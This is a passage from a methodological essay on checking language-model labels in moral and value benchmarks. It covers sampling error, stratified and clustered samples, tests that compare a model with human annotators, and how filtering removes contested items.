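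The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items checked, so halving it takes four times as many checks. The hypothetical team would need to check about 1,200 scenarios to reduce its margin from roughly ±3.2 points to ±1.6.

### Intervals for published samples

The next table gives Wilson intervals for samples that builders have published. It treats each sample as a random draw and leaves out the finite-population correction, which would narrow the intervals by about 6% at most.

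| Check | Failures in the sample | 95% interval | Failures implied in the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorensen and colleagues: entries that at least one of three workers rejected | 9% of entries, from 3,000 situations | 8.0–10.1% | 17,500–22,000 of 218,000 |
| Rao and colleagues: labels that most workers called wrong | about 39 of 300 | 9.7–17.3% | 250–450 of 2,633 |
| Jotautaitė and colleagues: grades that differed from the model's | about 8 of 108, if they counted dilemmas | 3.8–13.9% | 40–150 of 1,079 |
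| Liu and colleagues: scenes flagged for stereotypes | 10 of 100 | 5.5–17.4% | 70–220 of 1,264 |
| Morin and Marttinen Larsson: wrong labels in the larger set | 14 of 1,454 | 0.6–1.6% | 570–1,600 of 99,406 |

The ValuePrism figure has little sampling error, and its main limitation is the lenient question its workers answered. Jotautaitė and colleagues claim "over 92%" agreement, but a sample of 108 dilemmas is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 86% to 96%. Rao and colleagues' workers may have been hasty, but if we take their verdicts at face value, as many as one label in six could be wrong. *Values in the Wild* reports 98.8%, which is what 79 of 80 conversations would produce. If that was the count, the failure rate could be nearly 7%.

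### Rare labels

A sample can give a precise estimate of the overall error rate but only a rough one for the label that matters most. People confirmed 9 of the 21 "wrong" labels in the sample, so the Wilson interval for the confirmation rate is 24% to 63%. The full benchmark should contain about 700 "wrong" labels, of which people might confirm anywhere from 170 to 440.

The team already knows the model's label for every scenario, so it can sample from each label separately, a method called *stratified sampling*. This is more efficient than checking more scenarios at random, since only 7% of the extra ones would carry the rare "wrong" label. If the team checks 150 "wrong" labels and 150 "acceptable" ones and finds the same error rates within each group as before, the interval for the share of "wrong" labels confirmed narrows to 35–51%.

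The team must then reweight its results, because "wrong" labels make up half of the sample but only 7% of the dataset. It would find about 94 disagreements in 300 checks, and that raw rate of 31% would greatly overstate the benchmark's error rate. Weighting each label's error rate by its share of the dataset gives 0.07 × 57% + 0.93 × 5.4%, which is 9% again. The margin is ±3.4 points, against ±3.2 for the purely random sample. With the same 300 checks, the team gets a much more precise error rate for the rare label and a slightly less precise overall rate.

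The "acceptable" half of the sample is still necessary, because only it can contain wrongdoing that the model missed. In the original sample, people called 15 of the 279 "acceptable" scenarios wrong, which implies roughly 300 to 800 missed cases among the 9,300 in the benchmark. The common "acceptable" label may therefore cover more wrongdoing than the rare label does.

*IncompeBench* stratified its 385 pairs by the four relevance labels and by query style. It reported how often people agreed with each label, which showed that the model tended to call irrelevant songs slightly relevant. A sample of 385 gives a margin of ±5 points only for a single rate estimated from a simple random sample. Divided evenly among four labels, it leaves about 96 pairs for each, with a worst-case margin of ±10 points.

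### Several labels on one scenario

The formulas also assume that errors in the checked labels are independent. In value datasets one text often has several labels, and a model that misreads the text will probably get more than one of them wrong.

Suppose the invented team had tagged each scenario with five values, and its 300 checked labels came from 60 scenarios. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how far errors cluster within scenarios. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a scenario's labels are always all right or all wrong. With an error rate of 9% and ρ = 0.3, a label has a 36% chance of being wrong if another label on the same scenario is wrong. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. With *m* labels per scenario, it is

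1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

Dividing the 300 labels by 2.2 gives an *effective sample size* of 136, which widens the interval around the same 9% error rate from 6.3–12.8% to 5.3–15.0%. A team can estimate ρ from its own checks. If it hasn't, the safe choice is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size.

That advice is why the table of published samples lists "3,000 situations" for ValuePrism. Its workers rated about 21,000 entries, which would give a margin of 0.4 points if all were independent. Counting each situation once gives 1 point, which is still very good. The choice matters more for the 92% reported by Jotautaitė and colleagues, which has a margin of about 1 point if the 2,000 grades are independent and about 5 points if only the 108 dilemmas are.

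*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), a study of how people describe using chatbots for support, used a smaller sample. Two researchers checked a model's tags on 162 entries from 100 posts and found no errors in the tag that names the chatbot. By the rule of three, up to 1.9% of the 38,352 entries in the full dataset could still have the wrong chatbot, or up to 3% if each post counts as one observation.

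Adding checkers doesn't enlarge the sample either. Rao and colleagues had three workers answer five questions about each of 300 stories, which produced 4,500 answers but still a sample of 300 stories. A third worker makes the verdict on each story more reliable but adds no information about the stories nobody read.

### Error that differs between cultures or values

An average error rate can hide a group in which the labels are poor. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used one model to mark answers to three sets of problems as right or wrong, and people agreed with 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of its labels. The model's error rate was almost twice as high on the first set as on the second, though the task was the same. If each figure rests on 1,000 answers, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

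Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises researchers to validate separately for each language or cultural context and to check at least 20 to 30 items per category. That is enough to detect a very high error rate, but not to estimate the rate precisely. Three errors in 30 items give a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 26%, and even with no errors in 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

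Most spot checks fall well short of that for each group. NormAd-ETI has about 35 stories for each of its 75 countries, so a random sample of 300 contains about four per country. If all four passed, as many as half of that country's stories could still be faulty. To rule out four or more bad stories in a country, the builders would have to check 18 of its 35 and find no errors. Small groups need fewer checks than large ones, but doing this for every country would still mean checking about half the dataset.

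Morin and Marttinen Larsson spread their sample over about 85 combinations of decade and genre, in proportion to the size of each. This makes the overall estimate less vulnerable to chance imbalances in the sample, but it leaves about 17 lines per combination. Accuracy in the worst combination was 91.3% in one task and 87.5% in the other. Two errors in 23 lines would produce the first figure, and one error in eight would produce the second. The median combination was 100% correct, which for 17 lines is compatible with an error rate of 16%. The sample is large enough to support their overall claim of about 99% accuracy, but too small to show that accuracy held steady in every decade and genre.

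Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scenes per country, which checks each culture equally, but the pooled rate of 10% flagged for stereotypes must then be weighted by each country's share of the dataset. If seven of the ten flagged scenes came from the large Japanese set, the rate across the full dataset would be about 12%.

### Samples that nobody drew at random

These calculations assume that every item had a known chance of selection. Chiu and colleagues tested their value tags on five hand-picked Reddit posts, so their results cannot bound the error rate across 1,360 dilemmas. Checking the first 300 rows of a file sorted by country has the same problem. Törnberg adds that researchers must not use the validation items to improve the prompt, a condition that is easy to break. A prompt tuned to do well on those items will be more accurate on them than on the rest.

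Dropping unclear items from a random sample also makes it easier for the model. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a model classified texts by whether they involved concepts such as ambition or envy. Four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, and the researchers kept only the 360 and 471 with a confident label. The model was right on 98% and 93% of those. If it was wrong on every dropped example, its accuracy on the full samples would be about 89% and 88%. This is the worst case, and some borderline texts may have no right answer. But the texts the model labels without a human check presumably include borderline cases in similar proportions. The 98% and 93% therefore apply only to texts that people find clear.

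### Forty deliberately hard cases

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) instead checked the cases most likely to be wrong. They were studying whether models judge moral dilemmas differently in English and Chinese, using 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, each in both languages. To identify the moral considerations behind the verdicts, they had five language models rate every text from −2 to +2 on six moral foundations (this version of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality). They used the median rating as the label, which produced more than 22,000 synthetic labels.

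Two of the paper's authors, both fluent in the two languages, then rated 40 cases, consisting of 20 stories, half from each source, in both languages. They worked separately, without seeing the models' ratings. They used the same rubric as the models and had no practice round. Li and colleagues deliberately favoured stories on which the five models disagreed or on which verdicts flipped between languages. They describe the results as "worst-case estimates rather than population averages".

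The table compares the two people with each other, then their average with the machine label. Kappa here is weighted, so a gap of one point counts half as much as a gap of two.

| Foundation | Kappa, person with person | Kappa, people with machine label | Average gap, people and machine label | Within one point of the machine label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 78% |
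| Authority | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 85% |
| Proportionality | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 88% |
| Loyalty | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 90% |
| Equality | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 93% |

The last column, which Li and colleagues lead with, is less reassuring than it looks because agreement within one point is as loose a standard here as in Nie and colleagues' check. It also favors foundations that seldom come up, since most of their ratings are near 0. Equality has the best score in the column, yet the machine tended slightly to rank the stories on equality in the opposite order from people (a rank correlation of −0.27). Care has the worst score in the column but the best kappa, probably because the stories differ a good deal in how much harm they involve. The machine labels for care do follow human judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

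According to the paper, the weak foundations are weak because they are hard for people too. That explanation fits loyalty and equality fairly well, but not proportionality, on which the two people agreed with each other quite well and with the machine label no better than chance. The table also doesn't support the paper's statement that people found purity the hardest, since they agreed less on loyalty and equality.

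Li and colleagues also argue against a bias shared by all five models, reasoning that such a bias would make the models agree closely with one another and differ from the people. Instead the models varied widely, and on purity their kappa with the people ranged from −0.05 to 0.62. But some of this variation arose because the sample favoured stories on which the models disagreed. Like Yao and colleagues' practice of sending only disputed answers to people, such a sample also tends to miss mistakes that all the runs share. The 40 cases are a worst case for confusion among the models, but they may understate shared error.

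If errors do concentrate where models disagree, the hard sample overstates the error rate of the whole set, so agreement within one point on 78% of its care ratings is tolerable. The largest gaps between human and model ratings were mostly on purity in Chinese-language versions of the Chinese stories, including one that people rated −2 and the models rated +2. The paper warns readers about its purity findings.

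The sample can't be used to estimate the error rate for the 22,000 labels, because nobody knows how much more likely hard stories were to be selected. Even for hard stories alone, the estimate is imprecise. Nine misses in 40 on care give an interval of 12% to 38%, or 10% to 44% if the two versions of a story count as one. The kappas are even harder to generalize, because they depend on how widely the ratings vary, and ratings of stories chosen for disagreement may well vary more or less than ratings of the rest.

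A second, random sample from the stories that seemed easy would have made it possible to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a quarter of all texts counted as hard, and the labels were off by more than a point on 22.5% of those, as they were for care, and on 5% of the easy ones. The overall rate would be 0.25 × 22.5% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 9%. Checking 40 easy stories would have taken the two authors about as much work as checking the hard ones, and if all 40 had passed, the failure rate among easy stories could not plausibly exceed about 7%.

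## Matching human agreement as a reason to trust the labels

An error rate from a human check counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. But people also disagree with one another, so a human labeller would have produced some of the invented team's 27 disputes too. Suppose a second person had labelled the same 300 scenarios, also blind, and had agreed with the first on 91% of them. The model would then look no worse than a person. The team could reason that if people agree with one another at some level *H*, and the model agrees with people at *H* or above, then the model is as good as another person and its labels can be used in place of human ones.

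Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another accounts for the difficulty of the task, which a bare percentage does not. The model that tagged the Russian texts does well by this standard, since it matched people more often than the two people matched each other. *EUDAIMONIA* made the same kind of comparison. For Value FULCRA, Yao and colleagues relied on a weaker one, between GPT-4's agreement with itself and the annotators' agreement with one another. A model can agree with itself perfectly and still disagree with people, so that comparison supports the labels only if GPT-4 also agreed with the annotators.

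### Fourteen labelling tasks, done again

The fullest evidence for the argument comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which replicated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published political science papers. In one task, labellers decided whether a campaign message attacked an opponent. Thirteen language models and the paper's three authors, all PhD students in political science, each labelled 100 randomly drawn texts per task. The three authors used the same written instructions as the models and did not discuss hard cases.

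One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether a sentence from a party manifesto used moral language. Any two students agreed on about 85% of the sentences, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46. These figures imply that the students marked about 17% of the sentences as moral, and that when one marked a sentence, another did so only about 55% of the time.

Human agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive language, so the next table splits the tasks at an alpha of 0.4. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the rest.

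| Tasks | Alpha between people | Alpha between each model and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven more reliable tasks, including moral language | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the more reliable tasks, the best models matched the human level and the weakest fell well short of it. On the less reliable tasks, all 12 models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. These results are averages over seven tasks, so they don't show how the models did on moral language alone.

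The models also tended to disagree where people did. On the more reliable tasks, the chance that two randomly drawn models gave different labels was 7.5% for texts on which the three students were unanimous and 25% for texts on which they disagreed. The rise was nearly the same on the less reliable tasks. The models matched a student 66% of the time when the other two students disagreed and 89% when they agreed, but this is weaker evidence, because a third person's answer is hard for anyone to predict when two people disagree.

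These results suggest that many disputes come from unclear texts or instructions. The students tested this on one of the least reliable tasks, deciding whether Cold War advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and everybody labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smallest models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. So *H* depends on the instructions as well as on the people and the texts, and a model that agrees with people under vague instructions may be reproducing their confusion.

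Human agreement also depends on who the people are. The study recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts per task and agreed with the students less than the models did. Outside experts also labelled the texts for two of the tasks. On the easier half, the experts agreed with the models 90% of the time, but the crowd workers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. A builder who took *H* from the crowd workers could call a model "human-level" for reaching 60% agreement on texts where experts almost never disagree.

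The students concluded that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labellers to recent models. This seems right for tasks like theirs. They had no training or pilot round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. But they also redid three studies with detailed instructions from earlier researchers, and where they could compare themselves with the original annotators, they agreed with one another about as well as the originals had. The stronger models still did about as well as the students. It is harder to say how far the result carries over to moral datasets. A labeller can recognize moral language in a manifesto without deciding whether the manifesto is right.

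### Leaving one person out

The claim that a model labels "about as well as people" is vague, and two published tests try to make it exact. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced the earlier one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and compares how often that person and the model each match the remaining people.

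Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the invented scenarios and the researcher leaves out Ana. On one scenario Ben, Carla and the model all say "wrong" and Ana says "acceptable", so the model wins that scenario. If Ana and the model give the same label, they tie. They also tie if Ben and Carla disagree, because with only two possible labels, Ana and the model each match one of them. The result therefore depends on the scenarios where Ben and Carla agree and Ana and the model differ.

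Calderon and colleagues let the model win less often than Ana because its labels are much cheaper than hers. The allowed shortfall is 0.1 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.2 if they are experts. Suppose only Ana matches the others on 20 of the 300 scenarios, and only the model matches them on 12. The model is behind by eight scenarios, or 2.7 percentage points. This is significantly less in a t-test than the 10 points allowed for crowd workers, so the model counts as beating Ana. The researcher does the same for Ben and Carla, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the people.

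Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt wording. The results depended heavily on the margin. Almost every model failed almost everywhere with a margin below 0.05 and passed almost everywhere with a margin above 0.3. The paper allows the largest margin when the human annotators are experts, because experts cost more and are harder to match. This is a sensible way to decide how to spend a budget, but it is odd as evidence about the labels, since an expert's fee has no bearing on whether a cheaper label is wrong.

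Skewed labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose each person calls 8% of the scenarios wrong and any two people agree on 91%, so any two both say "wrong" on 3.5%. A program that always answers "acceptable" beats the person left out when that person says "wrong" and the other two say "acceptable", and it loses only when all three say "wrong". Its wins exceed its losses by 8 − 2 × 3.5, or one percentage point, so a program that ignores the scenarios scores slightly higher than every person and passes the test easily.

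Calderon and colleagues warn about this themselves. In one of their datasets, experts gave 89% of news summaries the top mark for consistency, and a model that always gave the top mark would have passed. Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts of the six models, but it passed on consistency because its scores were similarly lopsided. They propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In a moral dataset, this makes the few "wrong" scenarios count for as much in total as the many "acceptable" ones. A builder who uses the test on moral verdicts should apply this correction routinely.

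### Swapping one label for the model's

The test of Calderon and colleagues requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens on crowdsourcing sites. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by substituting labels instead of leaving people out. It requires at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone.

The researcher draws a random sample of items with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and draws three human labels for each. Then comes the substitution, in which the model's label replaces one of the three. The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels, and repeats the whole procedure several hundred times. The mixed alpha may be lower than the human one by a margin of

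0.1 × (1 − *H*)

where *H* is the human alpha. This lets disagreement grow by a tenth. (The formula is for panels of three. The margin shrinks for larger panels, where one label matters less.) The model passes if the mixed alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The lazy program fails this test. With the frequencies above, the human alpha is 0.39, and the margin allows it to fall to about 0.33. Replacing one label in three with "acceptable" lowers alpha to about 0.18, because alpha corrects for the agreement that comes from always choosing the common label.

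One can also calculate how closely a model must agree with people to pass. In a panel of three that includes the model, two of the three pairs of labels involve the model, so the mixed alpha is roughly (*H* + 2*M*) / 3, where *M* is the model's agreement with people. To pass, *M* must be higher than *H* − 0.15 × (1 − *H*), assuming the model uses each label about as often as people do. The table gives this minimum for a very large sample, and small samples require a higher *M*.

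| Agreement between people (*H*) | Lowest agreement with people that can pass (*M*) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | below 0 |

The model must nearly match people to pass when they agree well, but the test gets easier as their agreement falls, until a model with almost no relation to their answers can pass. Omar and colleagues also found this in simulations, where a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend running the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

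They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). When each model used its best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. The lower figure is the safer guide because trying several prompts and keeping the best result gives a weak model extra chances to pass.

Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. All the models passed on judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. On Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with moral judgments from an online community, human alpha was 0.38, so a mixed panel could fall to about 0.32 and still pass. Panels that included one of the five commercial models scored between 0.35 and 0.45,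 while those that included one of the six open models scored between 0.08 and 0.27. The claim that language models label moral judgments as well as people do would have been badly wrong for the open models.

The test can also pick out accurate models when the right answers are known. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on a set of photographs with known contents. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the other 36 did.

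A good model can often pass with a small sample. In simulations, a model that was better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. These are the sample sizes a good model needs to pass, not the sizes needed to estimate an error rate.

### As good as one person

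Both tests compare the model with a single typical annotator, but many human-labelled datasets use the majority label from three or more. If three people each label 90% of the items correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority label is right 97% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time could fairly replace one of the three, but it would make more than three times as many errors as the panel if it labelled the whole dataset alone, which is how most builders use it.

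A single model's mistakes are more uniform than those of a group of people. If one annotator in a large group tends to read sarcasm literally, the habit affects only the items that person labels. A model with the same habit applies it to every sarcastic text in the dataset, and the error can then be mistaken for a finding. Having several models vote helps only partly, since models often make the same mistakes.

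Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the model shares with people, as Omar and colleagues point out. On the NormAd-ETI story about Alex's lunch, a person and a model might both answer "acceptable" when the label is Neutral. Human labels would contain the same mistake, so it gives no reason to prefer people to the model, but that doesn't justify treating the model's labels as ground truth. For a label that applies a written definition, someone who knows the definition well could answer a few items in advance, and comparing the labels with those answers would expose a shared misreading.

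### When people barely agree

*MoralCLIP* is an example of the argument when *H* is low. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) built a system that groups images and captions by their moral content. They needed many more labelled images than people had rated, so they trained an image classifier (not a language model) on an existing set of human-rated pictures. The classifier labelled about 12,600 of the 15,000 images in their collection, marking each as showing the virtue, the vice or neither for each of five moral foundations.

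Twelve people labeled 200 of the images to check the classifier, with three people labeling each image. One person whose answers hardly varied was later excluded. The table compares the agreement among people with the classifier's agreement with their majority label.

| Foundation | Krippendorff's alpha between people | Cohen's kappa between classifier and majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.417 | 0.451 |
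| Purity | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| In-group loyalty | 0.293 | 0.338 |
| Authority | 0.217 | 0.024 |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 0.233 |

On care, loyalty and fairness, the classifier agrees with the majority at least as well as people agree with one another, so by this argument it is as good as another person. For fairness, that means a kappa of 0.233, which is low, though it counts as "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. On authority, the classifier's agreement with the majority is no better than chance, and on purity it is little more than half the human figure. Condez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the check validates the classifier's labels for training. They point out that the classifier does best on care, where people also agree most, and worst on authority, where people agree less. The pattern is loose, since purity has the second-highest human agreement and the second-lowest classifier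 agreement.

The comparison also favours the classifier because it was scored against the majority label, while the people were compared with one another. The majority of three people is usually steadier than any one of them, so a labeller of ordinary quality will agree with it more often than with an individual. The classifier's score also excludes the images without a majority, which were presumably the hardest and made up between 5% and 16% of the images, depending on the foundation.

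Condez and colleagues defend the low human figures by noting that earlier moral datasets report similar ones. They are right, and their work was not unusually careless. But a low *H* can come from vague instructions or from real differences of opinion, and the remedies differ. Builders can improve vague instructions, as the students did when they raised their alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. Clearer instructions will not remove real disagreement about whether a picture shows respect for authority, and in that case no single label is the right one to match.

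Omar and colleagues suggest a minimum alpha of 0.2, which would exclude only fairness among the five foundations. This minimum keeps out models that answer at random, as they intended, but meeting it does not make labels dependable. With two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.2 means that two people agree on 60% of items, compared with 50% by chance. Labels that a second person would reproduce only 60% of the time are of little use as an answer key, whether people or a model supplied them.

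### The typical answer and the people who give another

When people are divided, a model can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, just by giving the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people would call each scenario wrong and 40% would call it acceptable. Two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers "wrong" agrees with a randomly drawn person 60% of the time. The model scores eight percentage points higher without being any better at moral judgment.

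Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For labels such as "wrong" and "acceptable", a labeller gets a perfect score on their test by giving the majority answer on every item, and for numerical ratings by giving the average. People seldom do either all the time. This may explain why, on the less reliable tasks in the replication, the models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. The models may instead have applied the instructions more consistently, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the alphas alone. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded, adding the model also raised the panel's agreement.

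One argument for majority labels is that most datasets need one label per item, and that the label should reflect what annotators have in common. This is a good argument for a dataset that claims to record a group's prevailing view, because its builders want the majority view, and a model that finds it reliably does the job better than one member of the group. The argument is much weaker for a dataset that presents its labels as correct moral verdicts. If 60% of annotators judged an act wrong and 40% disagreed, the answer key would list the act simply as "wrong", and a model that sided with the 40% would lose the point.

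The majority label can also reflect the views of the larger of two groups that disagree. Omar and colleagues simulated this and found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. They then ran the test on real chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool, but only one passed within each of 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three all failed among Latinx raters.

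Even a model that should pass in every group, with a 95% chance of doing so in each, would pass in all 13 only about half the time if the results were independent. The three failures came from the same raters' labels, so they could reflect one set of noisy ratings. Human alpha on the dataset was only 0.20 overall, which is the recommended minimum. The example is better evidence that a pooled result can hide a poor fit with one group than that these models misjudge what Latinx people consider safe.

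Builders who care about such groups can run the test separately in each, provided that every item has three labels from that group. For cases without group labels, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it makes the panel agree too much or too little. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to items that only one annotator flagged, since on hate speech that annotator may be the only one who recognised the insult. Each remedy requires builders to decide in advance whose views the labels represent.

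### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's verdicts while giving different reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* tested this with 500 short items from ETHICS, an established benchmark of moral judgments. The test used 100 items from each of five areas, which were everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, as did seven models. In the first three areas, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list.

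The three leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, while two people matched each other on 88.1%. By this argument, the models label as well as another person.

That conclusion is slightly too favourable, again because the models were compared with a majority. If the people's disagreements were random slips, their majority would be more accurate than any of them, and an additional person would match it about 93% of the time. If the disagreements all fell on items that split people evenly, an additional person would match it only about 88% of the time. The commercial models are therefore between zero and four percentage points behind another person. The paper also gives a kappa of about 0.85 for these models and 0.755 for the people, but the two can't be compared because they imply chance agreement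 of about 22% for the models and 51% for the people. The researchers must have pooled the five areas differently in the two calculations. If chance agreement were 51% for both, the models' kappa would be about 0.76 to 0.77.

People and models agreed less on reasons than on verdicts. For everyday morality and excuses that raised a moral issue, they could each tick several of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured *overlap*, the number of principles both ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. For the other two questions, which allowed only one choice, the researchers counted identical choices.

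| Question about reasons | Two people | A person and a model | Two commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which principles make this act wrong? (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Which principles bear on this excuse? (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Is the excuse irrelevant, impossible to avoid, right or wrong? (same choice) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Is the treatment deserved, undeserved, or partial? (same choice) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

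On all four questions, a model's reasons were further from a person's than another person's were, by a modest 3 to 10 points. The middle column includes four weaker open models along with the commercial ones, and people's reasons also differed a great deal from one another's. The more important result is in the last column, where the commercial models' reasons were much like one another's, so having several of them vote would not bring the reasons closer to what people say.

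The differences also followed a pattern. When asked why an excuse failed, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether one must pay the toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong.

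For everyday wrongs, people and models both named harm most often. Among the other reasons, the commercial models chose disrespect more often than people did (26% against 18%), while people more often chose broken promises and dishonesty. An answer key with only "wrong" and "not wrong" would not record these differences, and a verdict score would not predict them. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human mix than Claude's was.

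All five annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds, so people elsewhere may give a different mix of reasons. The paper acknowledges that the reason a model ticks may not be what produced its verdict. For example, the models may have labeled the toll-booth case "morally wrong" for a superficial reason but rejected the excuse for a good one.

If a dataset contains only verdicts and the team checked a random sample of them, how the model reached its verdicts matters little for the unchecked items. The agreement rate already covers items like those in the sample, including any on which a different reason led to a different verdict. The model's reasons matter more when builders validate it on one set of scenarios and then use it to label another. Suppose the driver of the stolen car had said, "No, because this booth only takes cards." A person who judges whether the excuse bears on the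 duty would accept it, but a labeller who reacts to the theft would not.

The reply doesn't help with value tags, because a value tag is itself a label for the reason. The labels in *DailyDilemmas* and ValuePrism record which values are at stake, which is close to what the table measures. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* gives evidence that a model can match people's verdicts about as well as another person does, but match the principles behind those verdicts less well than another person would. Agreement on verdicts therefore can't replace checking the tags.

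## Discarding rejected items and the drift toward easy moral consensus

Dataset builders often delete an item when checkers reject its label or can't agree on one, so people who use the released dataset never see it. Some of these items are defective, such as a story that contradicts itself. Others are sound dilemmas that divide people, and removing them makes the dataset easier and makes moral opinion look more unanimous than it is.

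### How much agreement an item needs

The strictest common rule drops an item if any checker rejects it. When checkers can only accept or reject a label, this keeps only the items that all of them accept. The rule would have removed 9% of the ValuePrism entries that people checked, while a majority rule would have removed almost none. If three people instead label an item themselves as "acceptable" or "wrong", at least two always agree, so a majority rule by itself removes nothing.

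*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark, from which *Agreement Is Not Alignment* later took its 500 items. ETHICS usually kept an item only if at least four of five people who labelled it afresh agreed. Items about character traits needed three out of three, rankings in the utilitarian part needed a majority of seven, and Reddit posts needed 95% of at least 100 votes. The paper counts only the items left after cleaning, so the share that these rules removed is unknown.

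Letting models choose what to discard tends to remove far more. Chetvergov and colleagues lost two-thirds of their texts by requiring two models to agree, and Jotautaitė and colleagues dropped more than half of their dilemmas, largely on GPT-4o's scores. Models can also agree on a wrong label. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), a benchmark on the attitudes that Chinese texts convey, kept labels on which two models agreed. Experts then audited a sample and found 92.0% acceptable. The paper estimates that 3.1% of the whole dataset is contaminated. That estimate counts about 1,600 items that remained uncertain after a model settled disputes, but it appears to leave out the 8% of agreed labels that the experts did not accept.

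### How NormViz lost 61% of its image pairs

Yerukola and colleagues describe their filters in unusual detail. They started with 7,463 social norms from 16 countries, of which 5,783 came from NormAd, whose builders had already filtered it. GPT-4o scored each norm from 0 to 10 for how clearly a picture could show it, and the team kept norms that scored at least 7. A test that uses images needs such a filter, but it limits the benchmark to norms that are easy to picture, such as rules about chopsticks, and excludes ones such as "remain humble."

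The team merged duplicates, which cut the list by about half, and then generated or retrieved pairs of images. One image was meant to show someone following or breaking a norm, and the other a neutral version of the scene. For example, one might show chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice and the other a person reaching for food with them. An automatic measure scored how well each image matched its description from 0 to 1. The team kept only images that scored above 0.7 and that GPT-4o then rated "good" rather than "partial" or "bad". This left 8,456 pairs.

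The team recruited 212 people from the 16 countries to check every pair. To qualify, they had to label at least four out of five clear-cut pairs correctly. The plan was for three people to do three tasks for each pair:

- rate how well each image matched its description
- label each image as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral in their culture
- confirm that both images were about the same norm

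A pair survived if nobody rated either image a bad match, a majority agreed on the cultural labels, and the annotators confirmed the norm. The team also dropped pairs whose two images had received the same label. In the end, 3,272 pairs passed. (The paper gives the pass rate as 38.6% of annotations, but the figure fits the share of pairs.)

The single pass rate combines failures with different causes. The 5,184 lost pairs could include badly drawn images as well as good images of gestures that people in Kenya, for example, interpret differently. Missing answers may also have made the rule stricter. After removing spam, the team had 21,743 annotations, or about 2.6 per pair, so some pairs had fewer than three. If only two people labelled a pair, a majority required both to agree.

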